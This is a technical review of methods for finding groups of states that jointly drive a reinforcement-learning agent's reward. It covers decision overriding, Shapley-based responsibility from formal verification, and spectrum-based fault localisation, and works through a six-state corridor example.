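# Identifying groups of states that jointly drive a reinforcement-learning agent's behaviour

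## Policies, states and what it means to override a decision

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to choose actions that bring it reward. The task may be playing a video game, solving a maze or controlling a robot. Training usually produces a neural network that picks an action in every situation the agent meets. A run of a thousand steps therefore contains a thousand decisions, and it is hard to see from outside which of them earned the reward. Pouget, Chockler and colleagues (2020) conjecture in *Ranking Policy Decisions* that only a small fraction of these decisions do better than a trivial substitute, such as repeating the previous action.

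The conjecture suggests replacing the agent's chosen action with the trivial action in certain situations and measuring how much reward remains at the end of the run. If the reward hardly falls, those decisions contributed little to it. Testing decisions one at a time fails when they matter only in combination, because overriding either of two has no effect but overriding both sharply reduces the reward. Methods for finding such groups of situations are few and recent, and they rely on a small set of definitions.

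### The decision process

Researchers usually describe the agent's task as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set $S$ of states, a set $A$ of actions, a transition function $P$, a reward function $R$ and a discount factor $\gamma$. A state is the situation the agent is in when it chooses an action; in a video game it is roughly the current screen. $P(s' \mid s, a)$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and $R(s, a)$ is the immediate reward for taking that action. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action.

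A policy $\pi$ is the rule that gives the agent's action in each state. It may be deterministic, with one action per state, or give each action a probability. A run lasts until the agent reaches a goal state or a failing state, or until time is up, as described in *Learning to Identify Critical States for Reinforcement Learning from Videos* (2023). Training algorithms usually maximise the discounted sum $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$, where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and a $\gamma$ below 1 makes later rewards count for less. The undiscounted total, which is the game's score, is easier to interpret when judging a trained agent, and "return" here means that total. The environment and sometimes the policy involve chance, so a single run is weak evidence and experimenters average over several.

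### Overriding a decision

An override needs something to put in place of the policy's choice: the default action, $d$. Pouget and colleagues tried two. One repeats the previous action. The other picks an action at random, once per state, and keeps to it if the agent comes back to that state later in the run. The choice is up to the experimenter, and the default could even be a complete second policy. A state in which the default replaces the policy's action is a mutated state, and every other state is normal. Write $S_M$ for the set of mutated states, $s_t$ for the state at step $t$, and $h_t$ for the history of the run up to that point, meaning every state met so far and every action already taken. The agent now acts by the rule

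$$
\pi_{S_M}(h_t) =
\begin{cases}
d(h_t) & \text{if } s_t \in S_M,\\
\pi(s_t) & \text{otherwise.}
\end{cases}
$$

The default needs the history because "repeat the previous action" depends on what that action was. The experimenter doesn't change or retrain the network, and only needs to be able to query the policy and run the environment.

The agent regains control at the next normal state, which may be one it would never have reached on its own. The return therefore reflects both how much worse the default was at that moment and how well the policy recovers afterwards. If a policy recovers easily from a slip, many of its decisions will look unimportant.

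Game screens rarely repeat pixel for pixel, so raw screens are poor units for keeping track of states. Experimenters usually use an abstraction function $\alpha$ to map many raw states to one abstract state, then mutate the abstract states. For Atari games, Pouget and colleagues crop the screen, turn it grey, shrink it to 18 × 14 pixels and round the brightness to whole numbers from 0 to 8. They first enlarge important objects, such as the player's character, so that these survive the shrinking. *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a stricter requirement, taken from earlier work, which shrinking a screen does not guarantee: states may share a group only if each action has nearly the same value in all of them under the best policy.

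In CartPole, a task in which a cart must keep a pole upright, Pouget and colleagues round the four numbers that describe the state and drop their signs, because the task is symmetric between left and right. They point out that dropping the signs works when the default is "repeat the previous action" but would fail for a default such as "push right", which helps when the pole leans one way and hurts when it leans the other. Dropping each sign separately also groups states in which the pole is falling with states in which it leans just as far but is swinging back upright, and the two may well need different pushes.

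A pruned policy keeps the original decisions in a chosen set of states, called normal states, and uses the default everywhere else, so it is $\pi_{S_M}$ with a large $S_M$. If a pruned policy with few normal states still earns most of the return, the original decisions in those states are enough to achieve that return.

### Importance of states and importance of features

Research on explaining such agents uses saliency maps more often than methods that identify important states. A saliency map marks the parts of the input, usually pixels, that most affect the action in one given state. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers and lists 32 that explain actions by saliency maps, 8 that summarise a policy by its critical states and 4 that pick out the important elements of a particular run.

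Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, make a saliency map by blurring. They blur a small patch of the current frame around pixel $(i,j)$, feed the blurred frame to the network and compare the raw action scores $\pi_u$ before and after:

$$
S_\pi(t,i,j) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\bigl\lVert \pi_u(I_{1:t}) - \pi_u(I'_{1:t}) \bigr\rVert^2 ,
$$

where $I_{1:t}$ is the sequence of frames up to time $t$ and $I'_{1:t}$ is the same sequence with the blur in the last frame. A patch that moves the scores a lot is salient. The return does not appear in the formula at all.

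One of their own examples shows how much the two measures can differ. Their Pong agent had learned a "kill shot" that its opponent could not return. Once the agent had played the shot, the saliency map centred entirely on the ball. The map correctly showed which pixels the network was responding to, but by then neither paddle could alter the outcome. *StateMask* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2023) uses the same game to explain importance in the other sense. A few random moves will probably do the agent no harm while the ball flies towards the opponent, but a random move will probably lose the point when the ball is about to reach the agent's own paddle.

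To make a saliency map, an experimenter changes what the agent sees and watches its action, whereas to test an override, the experimenter changes the action and watches the return. Guo, Wu and colleagues, in *EDGE*, object to feature-level explanations because such explanations do not show how sensitive the final reward is to the actions and states of a run, and so are of little help in finding out why an agent failed. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, found that people often draw unfalsifiable explanations from saliency maps, and suggest using the maps to form hypotheses. From here on, importance means the importance of states.

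### A corridor with six states

A small example shows how groups arise. An agent moves through a corridor by compass directions, and the default action repeats the last move, which means going straight on. The agent enters from the west, so its last move on arrival was a step east.

```
           wall   exit   exit
            |      ^      ^
            B ---> C ---> D --- wall
            ^
            F
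            ^
     E ---> A --- wall
```

Under the trained policy, the agent continues east at E, turns north at A, continues north at F and turns east at B. At C it turns north into the exit. If something makes it miss the turn at C, it reaches D and turns north there, through a second opening that leads to the same exit. A step into a wall ends the run. The return is 1 if the agent gets out, however long it takes, and 0 otherwise.

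E and F lie on straight stretches, where the default is as good as the policy. A missed turn at A or B ends at a wall. The run therefore succeeds exactly when A and B are normal and at least one of C and D is normal. Each of the six states can be normal or mutated, which makes 64 possible mutated sets:

| A and B | C | D | What happens | Return | Number of mutated sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
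| both normal | normal | normal | exit at C | 1 | 4 |
| both normal | normal | mutated | exit at C, D never reached | 1 | 4 |
| both normal | mutated | normal | passes C, exit at D | 1 | 4 |
| both normal | mutated | mutated | passes C and D, hits the wall | 0 | 4 |
| at least one mutated | either | either | hits the wall at the first missed turn | 0 | 48 |

E and F can have either status in every row, so only 12 of the 64 sets let the agent out.

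A *sufficient group* is a set of states whose original decisions keep most of the return even when all other states are mutated. In the corridor, the smallest sufficient groups are {A, B, C} and {A, B, D}. A *necessary group* is a set of states whose mutation destroys much of the return even when all other states are normal. The smallest necessary groups are {A}, {B} and {C, D}. C and D form a necessary group because the agent can do without either one, but not both.

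Necessity and sufficiency are linked because mutating a group and leaving the rest normal is the same as keeping only the rest. If a run can only succeed or fail, a group is therefore necessary exactly when the states outside it are not sufficient. {C, D} is necessary because keeping only {A, B, E, F} does not get the agent out. When returns are graded, the experimenter has to choose a threshold for "most" and "much". Pouget and colleagues, for example, report how many states they must restore to regain 50% and 90% of the original performance.

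Both kinds of group appear in the literature, though not always under these names. *Clustered Policy Decision Ranking* (Levin and Chockler, 2024) collects sets of states that bring a large reward when all other states are mutated, and sets that sharply reduce the reward when they are mutated themselves. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Yu and Xing, 2025) describes two checks on an explanation. Performance should drop when the states the explanation marks as critical are removed, and should hardly change when the others are removed.

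### What single-state tests miss

Suppose an experimenter starts from the trained policy and mutates one state at a time. The return falls to 0 for A and B but stays at 1 for C, D, E and F, so this test cannot distinguish the two ways into the exit from the two straight stretches. Starting with all six states mutated is worse. The agent walks east past A into the wall, and restoring any one or two states leaves the return at 0. Restoring three states leads to success for only 2 of the 20 possible triples.

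McNamee and Chockler (2021), in *Causal policy ranking*, measure importance in the first of these ways. They take the expected return when the policy chooses every action and subtract the expected return when the action at one step is random and the policy chooses the rest. If the corridor's default action replaces the random one, the difference is 1 at A and B and 0 at the other four states. McNamee and Chockler leave combinations of actions in different states to future work.

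Another common measure needs no override. *Co-Activation Graph Analysis of Safety-Verified and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) describes a critical state as one where the choice of action has a large effect on the reward, which researchers often detect by the gap between the network's highest and lowest action scores. With accurate scores, that gap is 1 in all six corridor states, because in each the best move still leads out and some other move runs into a wall. The measure identifies states where an agent could ruin its run, but it does not separate the turns from the straights, so E counts as no less critical than A.

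Levin and Chockler motivate their work on groups with the idea that a single state cannot be especially important, particularly in complex environments. This is too strong if taken literally, because one decision is vital in a narrow passage with no second chance, as at A and B. It holds up better for restoration, since restoring the decision in any single corridor state achieves nothing. It also holds for mutation wherever the environment offers a second chance, as at D.

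All of this depends on the default. If the default were "go north", mutating A would do no harm, because the policy goes north there anyway, while mutating E would be fatal. The effect of "repeat the previous action" also depends on the task. In MiniGrid, a family of small grid mazes common in this research, the agent either turns or steps forward. Repeating a turn makes it turn again, so the policy also has to choose the step just after a corner. Pouget and colleagues nevertheless found the corridor's basic pattern in one such maze, where states in which the agent had to turn generally scored higher than states in which it walked straight ahead.

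### Why nobody can test every set

Since each state is either mutated or normal, $n$ states have $2^n$ subsets. Six states give 64, and a hundred give about $1.3 \times 10^{30}$. Considering only groups of a fixed size $k$ leaves $\binom{n}{k}$ groups, a number that still grows like $n^k$, as Levin and Chockler note.

Pouget and colleagues needed a little under 29 minutes to make 5,000 MiniGrid runs and compute a ranking from them, or about a third of a second per run. At that speed, testing every group of three among 1,000 states once would take nearly two years, and testing every group of five would take about 90,000 years. Where chance affects the outcome, each group would need more than one run. Abstraction reduces $n$, but even the shrunken Atari screens allow some $10^{240}$ different pictures, though only a tiny fraction of them appear in a game.

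Finding one group can take far fewer runs than testing them all. One procedure starts with every corridor state normal, mutates the states one after another, and undoes each mutation that breaks the run. In the order A to F, this takes six runs and leaves {A, B, D} normal; in the reverse order, it leaves {A, B, C}. Each pass yields only one group, which depends on the order. The result is guaranteed to contain no smaller group only if restoring a state never does harm. This holds in the corridor but may not hold in real environments. Pouget and colleagues observed that their pruned policies did not improve steadily as they restored states, because a restored decision can send the agent down a new path where other states are still mutated, and it may fail there.

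Pouget and colleagues, like Levin and Chockler, instead run the agent many times with randomly chosen mutated sets and analyse the returns. Pouget and colleagues score each state using spectrum-based fault localisation (SBFL), a software-testing technique. Levin and Chockler extract whole groups of states using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combinations of variables along which data vary most.

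## Theory: what a set of states is worth

Runs with random mutated sets estimate what a set of states is worth. The most exact definitions of that worth come from formal verification, the branch of computer science that deals with proving that a system meets a written specification. Researchers in this field usually have a complete model of the system, listing its states and the moves possible in each, so they can define a set's worth without running anything. Their definitions differ in what they assume happens in the states outside the set, and that assumption can reverse a ranking of sets.

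### Visits on successful runs

The simplest measure ignores what the agent does in a state and considers only whether successful runs pass through it. Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues (2015), in *Counterexample Explanation by Learning Small Strategies in Markov Decision Processes*, define the importance of a state $s$ under a policy $\pi$ as

$$
\mathrm{Imp}^{\pi}(s) = P^{\pi}(\text{the run visits } s \mid \text{the run reaches the target}).
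$$

The measure was designed to explain policies that drive a system with random behaviour, such as a network protocol, into an error, so the "target" is usually something bad. The estimate comes from simulating 10,000 runs that reach the target and counting how many visit $s$. In the worked example, the starting state has importance 1, a rarely visited side state has 5/995, and every other state except the target has 0.

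If an experimenter overrides the decisions in a set $M$ of states, runs that never enter $M$ are unchanged. By the definition of importance, the chance of reaching the target therefore falls by at most the fraction $\sum_{s \in M} \mathrm{Imp}^{\pi}(s)$. Brázdil and colleagues state a limiting version, in which any loss from changing the decisions in all states with importance up to $\Delta$ disappears as $\Delta$ shrinks to 0.

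They used the measure to compress policies into decision trees, repeating each decision in the training data in proportion to its state's importance. For a protocol with about 1.8 million states, a tree with 17 nodes reproduced the policy's success rate. For a model of a market investor with 35,893 states, a tree with 27 nodes came within 1%. The weighting explains only part of the trees' small size, since trees learned from the same successful runs with each visited state included once had 19 and 37 nodes.

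The guarantee works in only one direction. In the corridor, the trained agent passes through E and F every time it gets out, so both have importance 1, the same as A and B, even though the default action works just as well in E and F. The measure is good for discarding states, but it cannot distinguish turns from straight stretches.

### A game against an adversary

Mascle, Baier and colleagues (2021), in *Responsibility and verification*, start from sets. Their system is a finite graph of states, with one or more possible moves in each, and the specification determines which runs are acceptable. Take any set $T$ of states. A player called Sat chooses the move whenever the system is in a state of $T$ and tries to meet the specification. An opponent, Unsat, chooses everywhere else and tries to violate it. The value of the set is

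$$
val(T) =
\begin{cases}
1 & \text{if Sat can win whatever Unsat does},\\
0 & \text{if Unsat can win whatever Sat does.}
\end{cases}
$$

For the allowed specifications, one of the two players always has a winning strategy, so every set has a value. A set with value 1 is sufficient in a very strict sense, because it guarantees success even if everything outside it goes as badly as possible.

Mascle and colleagues divide this worth among individual states using the Shapley value, which economists devised for splitting the proceeds of a joint venture. Suppose Sat starts with all $n$ states and hands them to Unsat one at a time in random order. If Sat can win with all the states but not with none, exactly one handover makes Sat unable to win. A state's importance is the probability that it is the state given up in that handover.

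The same number comes from counting critical pairs. A pair $(s, T)$ is critical if $val(T \cup \{s\}) = 1$ and $val(T) = 0$, so that $s$ makes the difference when Sat holds exactly $T$ besides. Then

$$
\mathcal{I}(s) = \sum_{(s,T)\ \text{critical}} \frac{|T|!\,(n-|T|-1)!}{n!},
$$

where the numerator counts the orders in which exactly the states of $T$ remain after Sat gives up $s$.

Mascle and colleagues illustrate this with a system that monitors a server. The system sends the server a test request from the state "check". A correct answer leads to "ok" and a wrong one leads to "fail". At "ok" the system may test again or wait. The specification requires infinitely many tests and only finitely many wrong answers. Sat needs to control both "ok" and the server, since Unsat could otherwise wait forever or answer wrongly forever. Each of these two therefore has importance 1/2, and the other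 states have importance 0.

Adding a backup server lets the system choose in "check" which of the two servers to ask. Sat now needs "ok" and any two of the other three states. With both servers, every answer is correct, and with "check" and one server, the system can always ask the reliable one. A server is critical when $T$ contains "ok" and exactly one of "check" and the other server. These two pairs each have weight $2!\,1!/4! = 1/12$, so the server's importance is 1/6. "Check" has the same importance by the same calculation. "Ok" is critical with each of the three pairs of other states and with all three, so its importance is $3/12 + 1/4 = 1/2$.

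An older measure, the degree of responsibility, uses only the smallest critical pair and equals 1 divided by the number of states in it. Adapted to this game, it gives all four states 1/3, which does not reflect the special position of "ok". Baier, Funke and colleagues (2021) explain in *From Verification to Causality-based Explications* that counting all the pairs is preferable because a state that can change the outcome in many different groups depends less on any particular partner. They also extend the value to systems with random transitions, where the value of a set is the highest probability of success that Sat can guarantee.

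The same definition applies if one divides the states into blocks $S_1, \dots, S_n$ and lets Sat hand over whole blocks. This measures groups that someone has already proposed, but does not find them.

### The corridor with a default and with an adversary

A mutated state is less adversarial than one Unsat controls, because the default action is fixed rather than chosen to oppose Sat. A normal state is also more limited than one Sat controls, because the agent follows its trained policy there even when a better action exists. Shapley's formula still applies if $v(T)$ is the expected return when the states in $T$ are normal and all others are mutated. The corridor is an invented example, so the values below are new calculations, not published results.

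If the default is to go straight on, the agent needs A, B and either C or D. E and F have value 0, so we only need to consider the 24 orders of A, B, C and D. When we restore the states one by one, C is decisive only if it comes third, after A and B and before D. This happens in 2 of the 24 orders, so C's value is 1/12, and so is D's. A and B share the remaining 10/12 equally, so each has a value of 5/12.

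An adversary that controls any state on the agent's route can steer the agent into a wall. Sat therefore requires the agent to control E, A, F, B and C, and each of the five has value 1/5. D has value 0, because an agent that controls C leaves there, and an adversary that controls C never lets the agent reach D.

| State | Share of successful runs that visit it | Shapley value, default action | Shapley value, adversary |
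|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 1 | 5/12 | 1/5 |
| C | 1 | 1/12 | 1/5 |
| D | 0 | 1/12 | 0 |
| E, F | 1 | 0 | 1/5 |

The straight stretches move from the bottom of the ranking to a tie for first, and the second chance at D disappears. A state scores well with a default if the policy's choice there beats the simple default, and with an adversary if a bad move there would be fatal. An engineer worried about sabotage or faulty controls needs the adversary's ranking. The default is better for finding which learned decisions earn the reward, although the answer holds only for that default.

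The two games also differ in what an importance of 0 implies. Against an adversary, gaining control of more states never hurts Sat, because a winning strategy already works whatever the adversary does in those states. Importance is therefore never negative, and a state with importance 0 makes no difference in any combination. Under a fixed default, restoring a decision can lower the return, as Pouget and colleagues saw with their pruned policies. A state's Shapley value can then be negative, or it can be 0 because its helpful and harmful effects cancel.

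If we treat C and D as one block, the agent needs A, B and the block, so each has value 1/3. The block is worth twice the total value of C and D as separate states, and A and B have lost value although nothing about them changed. Baier, Klatt and colleagues (2025) point out in *Backward Responsibility in Transition Systems Beyond Safety* that a block's value is generally not the sum of its members' values, and that a block with value 0 may contain states with positive values. Adding up single-state scores is therefore a poor way to score a group.

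### Whether two states reinforce or replace each other

Shapley values alone do not show which states belong together. Baier and colleagues describe a system in which four states have the values 5/12, 5/12, 1/12 and 1/12, the same as in the corridor. In their system, either high-valued state can avert the failure by itself, while the two low-valued ones can do so only together. In the corridor, the agent needs both high-valued states, A and B, but only one of C and D.

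Mascle and colleagues prove that a state's importance stays the same when one replaces the specification with its opposite. A state therefore has the same Shapley value whether one computes it from sufficient groups or from necessary ones. The corridor's necessary groups, {A}, {B} and {C, D}, follow the same pattern as the 2025 example.

Michel Grabisch and Marc Roubens (1999), in *An axiomatic approach to the concept of interaction among players in cooperative games*, set out a measure that does distinguish the two patterns, now known as the Shapley interaction index. For two states $i$ and $j$ and a set $T$ containing neither, let

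$$
\Delta_{ij}(T) = v(T \cup \{i,j\}) - v(T \cup \{i\}) - v(T \cup \{j\}) + v(T).
$$

This is the gain from adding both states minus the gains from adding each one separately. It is positive if the two reinforce each other and negative if one can replace the other. The index is a weighted average over all such sets:

$$
I(i,j) = \sum_{T} \frac{|T|!\,(n-|T|-2)!}{(n-1)!}\,\Delta_{ij}(T).
$$

The following values are also new calculations for the corridor with its default action. E and F never matter, so $n = 4$. A set $T$ has weight 1/3 if it contains zero or two states, and 1/6 if it contains one.

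- For A and B, $\Delta$ is 1 when $T$ is {C}, {D} or {C, D}, and 0 when $T$ is empty. The index is $1/6 + 1/6 + 1/3 = +2/3$.
- For C and D, $\Delta$ is $-1$ when $T$ is {A, B} and 0 otherwise, so the index is $-1/3$.
- For A or B paired with C or D, the index is $+1/6$.

The signs match the layout, since both turns are necessary and the two exits are alternatives. But they also depend on what $v$ measures. If $v$ measures the harm done by mutating states instead of the return from keeping them normal, every Shapley value stays the same and every interaction changes sign. C and D then score $+1/3$, because mutating both does harm that mutating either alone does not. Anyone who reports that two states "work together" should therefore say whether they jointly produce success or failure.

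A pairwise average can also hide a pattern among more than two states. In the system with the backup server, each pair drawn from "check" and the two servers has an index of $-1/6$. The two states reinforce each other when "ok" is the only other state in Sat, and replace each other when Sat also contains the third. The rule "any two of these three" can't be read from that number. Grabisch and Roubens also define the index for larger sets, but the number of sets to score then grows as fast as the number of candidate groups.

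### Blame for one failing run

All the values so far describe the system as a whole. After an accident, one may want to know which states could have prevented that run from failing. Work on verification calls this backward responsibility. *Backward Responsibility in Transition Systems Using General Power Indices* (Baier, van den Bossche and colleagues, 2024) defines it by changing Mascle's game. A state that lies on the failing run but outside the chosen set must repeat the move it made in that run. No move was observed for states off the run, so their behaviour has to be assumed. The optimistic version lets them help avoid the failure, and the pessimistic version gives the adversary control of them.

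Their example is a railway with three switches. The first sends a train to the second or the third, and each of those sends it either to its destination or onto an unfinished line. Before any accident, control of any two switches is enough to keep the train safe, so by Mascle's formula each is worth 1/3. Suppose a train then goes through switches 1 and 2 and crashes:

| Switch | Before any accident | After the crash, pessimistic | After the crash, optimistic |
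|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 0 |

In the pessimistic version, switch 3 bears some responsibility even though the train never reached it, because switch 1 could have sent the train there, and that would have helped only if switch 3 had also been set correctly. Baier and colleagues prove that in the optimistic version every responsible state could have averted the failure by itself, and that all responsible states have the same value. The optimistic values are therefore quick to compute but useless for finding groups. This result holds when the goal is to avoid a bad state and, as the 2025 paper shows, when it is to reach a target. For goals that the system must reach again and again, it may take two states together to make a run succeed, even in the optimistic version.

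In the corridor, each state's responsibility depends on the run. If the agent made its first two turns and then missed both exits, it acted correctly at A and B, so they have responsibility 0, while C and D have 1/2 each. Every state lies on this run, so the two versions agree. If the agent instead missed the turn at A, the optimistic version assigns all the responsibility to A. The pessimistic version divides it equally among A, F, B and C, because an adversary at F, B or C could still have made a run that turned correctly at A fail. These calculations are also new. Repeating the observed move serves as the default action here, and an assumption is needed only because states off the run have no observed move. A default such as "repeat the previous action" covers every state.

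*Responsibility in Actor-Based Systems* (Baier, Klüppelholz and Lehmann, 2024) applies both the forward-looking and the backward-looking values to blocks, which it calls actors. The blocks are formed from the program that describes the system, for instance by grouping all states in which a chosen variable has the same value. One example models a drive from Malmö to Västerås that starts at 8:00 and must end by 20:00, with the states grouped by hour. Only the blocks for 8, 9, 10 and 13 o'clock have positive values, so the navigator needs to be awake only during those hours. The 13 o'clock block has a positive value because a wrong turn in Stockholm would send the car to the far north.

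### What exact values cost

Mascle and colleagues worked out how hard these quantities are to compute for different kinds of specification:

| Specification | Value of one set | Does a state matter at all? | A state's importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | polynomial time | NP-complete | #P-complete |
| Any logical combination of "this happens infinitely often" | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete | polynomial memory |
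| Any formula of linear temporal logic, a standard language for specifications | doubly exponential time | doubly exponential time | doubly exponential time |

The top row best matches an agent that must reach a goal. Checking one set is easy. Finding out whether a state matters in any combination is NP-complete, so no fast general method is known, and finding one would also give fast methods for thousands of other problems. Computing the state's importance is #P-complete, which means it is as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical puzzle. Pessimistic backward responsibility is just as hard.

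These are worst cases. Baier, Klüppelholz and Lehmann note that the obvious algorithm takes time exponential in the number of players, which here are blocks of states, but only polynomial in the number of states. In 2025, Baier and colleagues used this fact in an algorithm that starts with a few large blocks and keeps splitting those that can change the outcome, until each such block is a single state. In a model with 999,002 states, only one of which mattered, it finished in under two seconds, while the method without splitting exceeded the 60-second limit. But on two artificial test models with 41 states, of which 21 mattered, both methods ran out of time. The approach works when few states matter, which Pouget and colleagues conjecture is the case for trained agents. It also requires a full model of the system, which experimenters rarely have for a video game.

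The hardness proof for reaching a target depends on Sat choosing its moves freely, so it does not necessarily apply to a fixed policy with a fixed default. In that setting, if nothing is random, one run is enough to find the value of a set. However, the formula still sums over $2^n$ sets, and there is no obvious way to shorten the sum without a model of the transitions.

Responsibility is usually approximated by sampling, as in the 2024 tool of Baier and colleagues, which handles models with thousands of states. The method draws random orders of the states and records which state is decisive in each. Against an adversary, extra control never hurts, so repeated halving can find the decisive state among 1,000 with about ten games per order. Under a default action, the return may rise and fall several times as states go back to normal, so each order takes about 1,000 runs. With 10,000 orders,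 the estimate for a state whose true value is 0.01 would have a standard error of roughly 0.001. This would take ten million runs, or about 40 days at the speed Pouget and colleagues reached in MiniGrid. Their own ranking needed far fewer runs, because each run counted towards the scores of all the states it visited.

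## Random perturbation scored one state at a time

Pouget and colleagues score states from runs with random mutated sets by adapting spectrum-based fault localisation (SBFL), a method for finding bugs in programs. In SBFL, a tester runs a program on many inputs, records which statements each run executes, and gives a higher rank to statements that turn up more often in failed runs than in successful ones. The tester then checks the highest-ranked statements first. For an agent, states take the place of statements, and random overrides produce the failures.

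### Mutating states during a run

Pouget and colleagues choose which states to mutate during the run, because choosing in advance would waste most of the choices on states the agent never meets. A run starts with no mutated states. When the agent meets a new abstract state, that state becomes mutated with probability $\mu$, the mutation rate, and otherwise stays normal. This choice holds for the rest of the run. Without this rule, a state visited ten times at a mutation rate of 0.2 would have an 89% chance of being overridden at least once, and frequent states would end up mutated in nearly every run.

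When a run ends, it passes or fails according to a condition the experimenter chose. In MiniGrid, where the trained agent's return averaged 0.88, a run passed if its return was at least 0.8. In CartPole, a run passed only if it reached the maximum return of 200, which means the pole never fell and the cart stayed in bounds. Pouget and colleagues made 5,000 runs for each of these tasks and list 1,000 for each of 23 Atari games. The mutation rate was 0.4 in CartPole and 0.2 elsewhere.

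SBFL works best when passes and fails are roughly balanced, and the experimenters tuned the settings by hand to achieve this. Almost every run fails if the mutation rate is too high, and many states are never mutated if it is too low. The method also gives no credit to a decision that only affects reward beyond the pass threshold.

The thresholds printed for Atari are puzzling. For 14 of the 23 games, including Breakout, the condition is a return of at least 0. Breakout scores can't be negative, so every run meets the condition, and with no failed runs, none of the formulas could tell states apart by outcome. An earlier version of the paper, with differently trained agents, gives a far more plausible threshold of 19 for a Breakout agent that averaged 23.1. The zeros may be a mistake, or the condition may have applied to some other scale, but nobody could reproduce the Atari rankings from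 the printed table.

### Four counts and four formulas

For each state $s$, Pouget and colleagues count the runs that visited it, in four classes:

- $a_{ep}$: $s$ was normal and the run passed
- $a_{ef}$: $s$ was normal and the run failed
- $a_{np}$: $s$ was mutated and the run passed
- $a_{nf}$: $s$ was mutated and the run failed

The letters come from software testing, where $e$ means that a test executed the statement and $n$ means that it did not. Ordinary SBFL includes tests that never reach a statement in that statement's $n$ counts, but here a run that never reaches a state is not counted for that state, so the totals differ from state to state.

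Four standard formulas turn the counts into a score:

$$
\text{Ochiai} = \frac{a_{ef}}{\sqrt{(a_{ef}+a_{nf})(a_{ef}+a_{ep})}}
\qquad
\text{Tarantula} = \frac{\frac{a_{ef}}{a_{ef}+a_{nf}}}{\frac{a_{ef}}{a_{ef}+a_{nf}}+\frac{a_{ep}}{a_{ep}+a_{np}}}
$$

$$
\text{Zoltar} = \frac{a_{ef}}{a_{ef}+a_{nf}+a_{ep}+\frac{10000\,a_{nf}\,a_{ep}}{a_{ef}}}
\qquad
\text{Wong-II} = a_{ef}-a_{ep}
$$

Ochiai is the geometric mean of the share of failed tests that executed the statement and the share of tests executing it that failed. Tarantula compares the share of failed tests that executed the statement with the share of passed tests that did, and equals 1/2 when the two shares are equal. Zoltar reduces a statement's score to nearly zero if some tests failed without executing it and others passed after executing it. Wong-II subtracts the number of passed tests that executed the statement from the number of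 failed tests that did, so the size of the score depends on how many tests executed it. No single formula is best for all programs, so Pouget and colleagues use all four.

### Which way the scores point

Taken literally, these definitions rank states backwards. Every formula gives a state a high score when its $a_{ef}$ is high, and for an agent $a_{ef}$ counts the failed runs that kept the policy's original decision in that state. The top-ranked states would therefore be those where following the policy accompanies failure, but the aim is to find states where overriding it accompanies failure.

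The table shows the size of the problem in the corridor. It gives expected counts for 1,000 runs at a mutation rate of 0.2, with "go straight on" as the default, then the scores from three versions of Tarantula. All the figures are new calculations.

| State | Normal, pass | Normal, fail | Mutated, pass | Mutated, fail | Tarantula as printed | Pass and fail exchanged | Normal and mutated exchanged |
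|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 492 | 308 | 123 | 77 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| A | 614 | 186 | 0 | 200 | 0.32 | 0.68 | 1 |
| F | 492 | 148 | 123 | 37 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| B | 614 | 26 | 0 | 160 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 1 |
| C | 512 | 0 | 102 | 26 | 0 | 1 | 0.86 |
| D | 102 | 0 | 0 | 26 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The formula as printed ranks the two straight stretches first. Starting from a fully mutated corridor, five of the six states would have to be restored in that order before the agent got out, compared with an average of 4.9 in a random order.

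Either exchange corrects the direction of the ranking, but they rank the turns differently. Exchanging pass and fail puts C and D on top, although the agent can do without either one, and the agent gets out only after four states are restored. Exchanging normal and mutated treats the override as the suspected bug, which is closer to the spirit of fault localisation. This puts A, B and D on top, which together are a sufficient group.

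The paper's text does not make clear which exchange the experiments used. It defines a fail as a run that misses the condition, assigns $e$ to unmutated states and sorts scores from high to low. The published conference version by Pouget and colleagues keeps all three definitions, and McNamee and Chockler use the same counts. *Explaining Image Classifiers using Statistical Fault Localization* (2019), an earlier paper by three of the same researchers, ranked the pixels of an image by masking random sets of them. It also counted masked images that kept their label as passing runs and ranked from high to low, so it does not settle the question either.

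Judging by the results, the experiments very likely include a reversal that the printed formulas lack. In CartPole, the reported scores are highest when the pole is close to falling, and policies that keep only the top-ranked states do far better than they should under the printed formulas. Anyone who reimplements the method has to choose how to correct the formulas and should report that choice.

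### Testing a ranking with pruned policies

The true ranking is unknown for large tasks, so Pouget and colleagues test theirs indirectly. They build pruned policies whose normal states are the top $r$ percent of the ranking, and measure how quickly the return recovers as $r$ rises from zero. Each pruned policy plays 100 runs in MiniGrid and CartPole and 50 in an Atari game. Atari scores are scaled so that random play is 0% and the trained agent is 100%.

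One measure of progress is the share of states restored, and the other is the share of steps on which the pruned policy follows the original one. The two differ because agents visit some states far more often than others.

Suppose a run of 100 steps spends 80 of them in ten recurring states and passes through 20 other states once each. Ranking by frequency restores the original policy in the ten recurring states first. The original policy is then used on 80% of the steps with only a third of the states restored, so the agent will probably do well whether or not those particular decisions matter. Frequency ranking (FreqVis), the obvious baseline, therefore looks good at first glance when measured by states restored, but poor when measured by steps. McNamee and Chockler point out that a ranking may instead favour states that are vital but rarely reached. The agent then still takes the default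 action on most steps after many states have been restored.

With SBFL's ranking, regaining 90% of the original return required restoring 49% of the states in MiniGrid and 31% in CartPole, compared with 99% and 65% for a random ranking. In Breakout, 10% of the states were enough, but the agent met them so often that it followed the original policy on 54% of its steps. In six of the Atari games, the return never reached 90% of the original.

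The results for regaining half the return cover more games and show how much the choice of scale matters. The figures in this selection are percentages:

| Task | States restored, SBFL | States restored, random | Steps following the policy, SBFL | Steps following the policy, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 6 | 46 | 13 | 47 |
| MiniGrid | 35 | 85 | 49 | 66 |
| Krull | 19 | 64 | 20 | 57 |
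| Pong | 10 | 50 | 33 | 42 |
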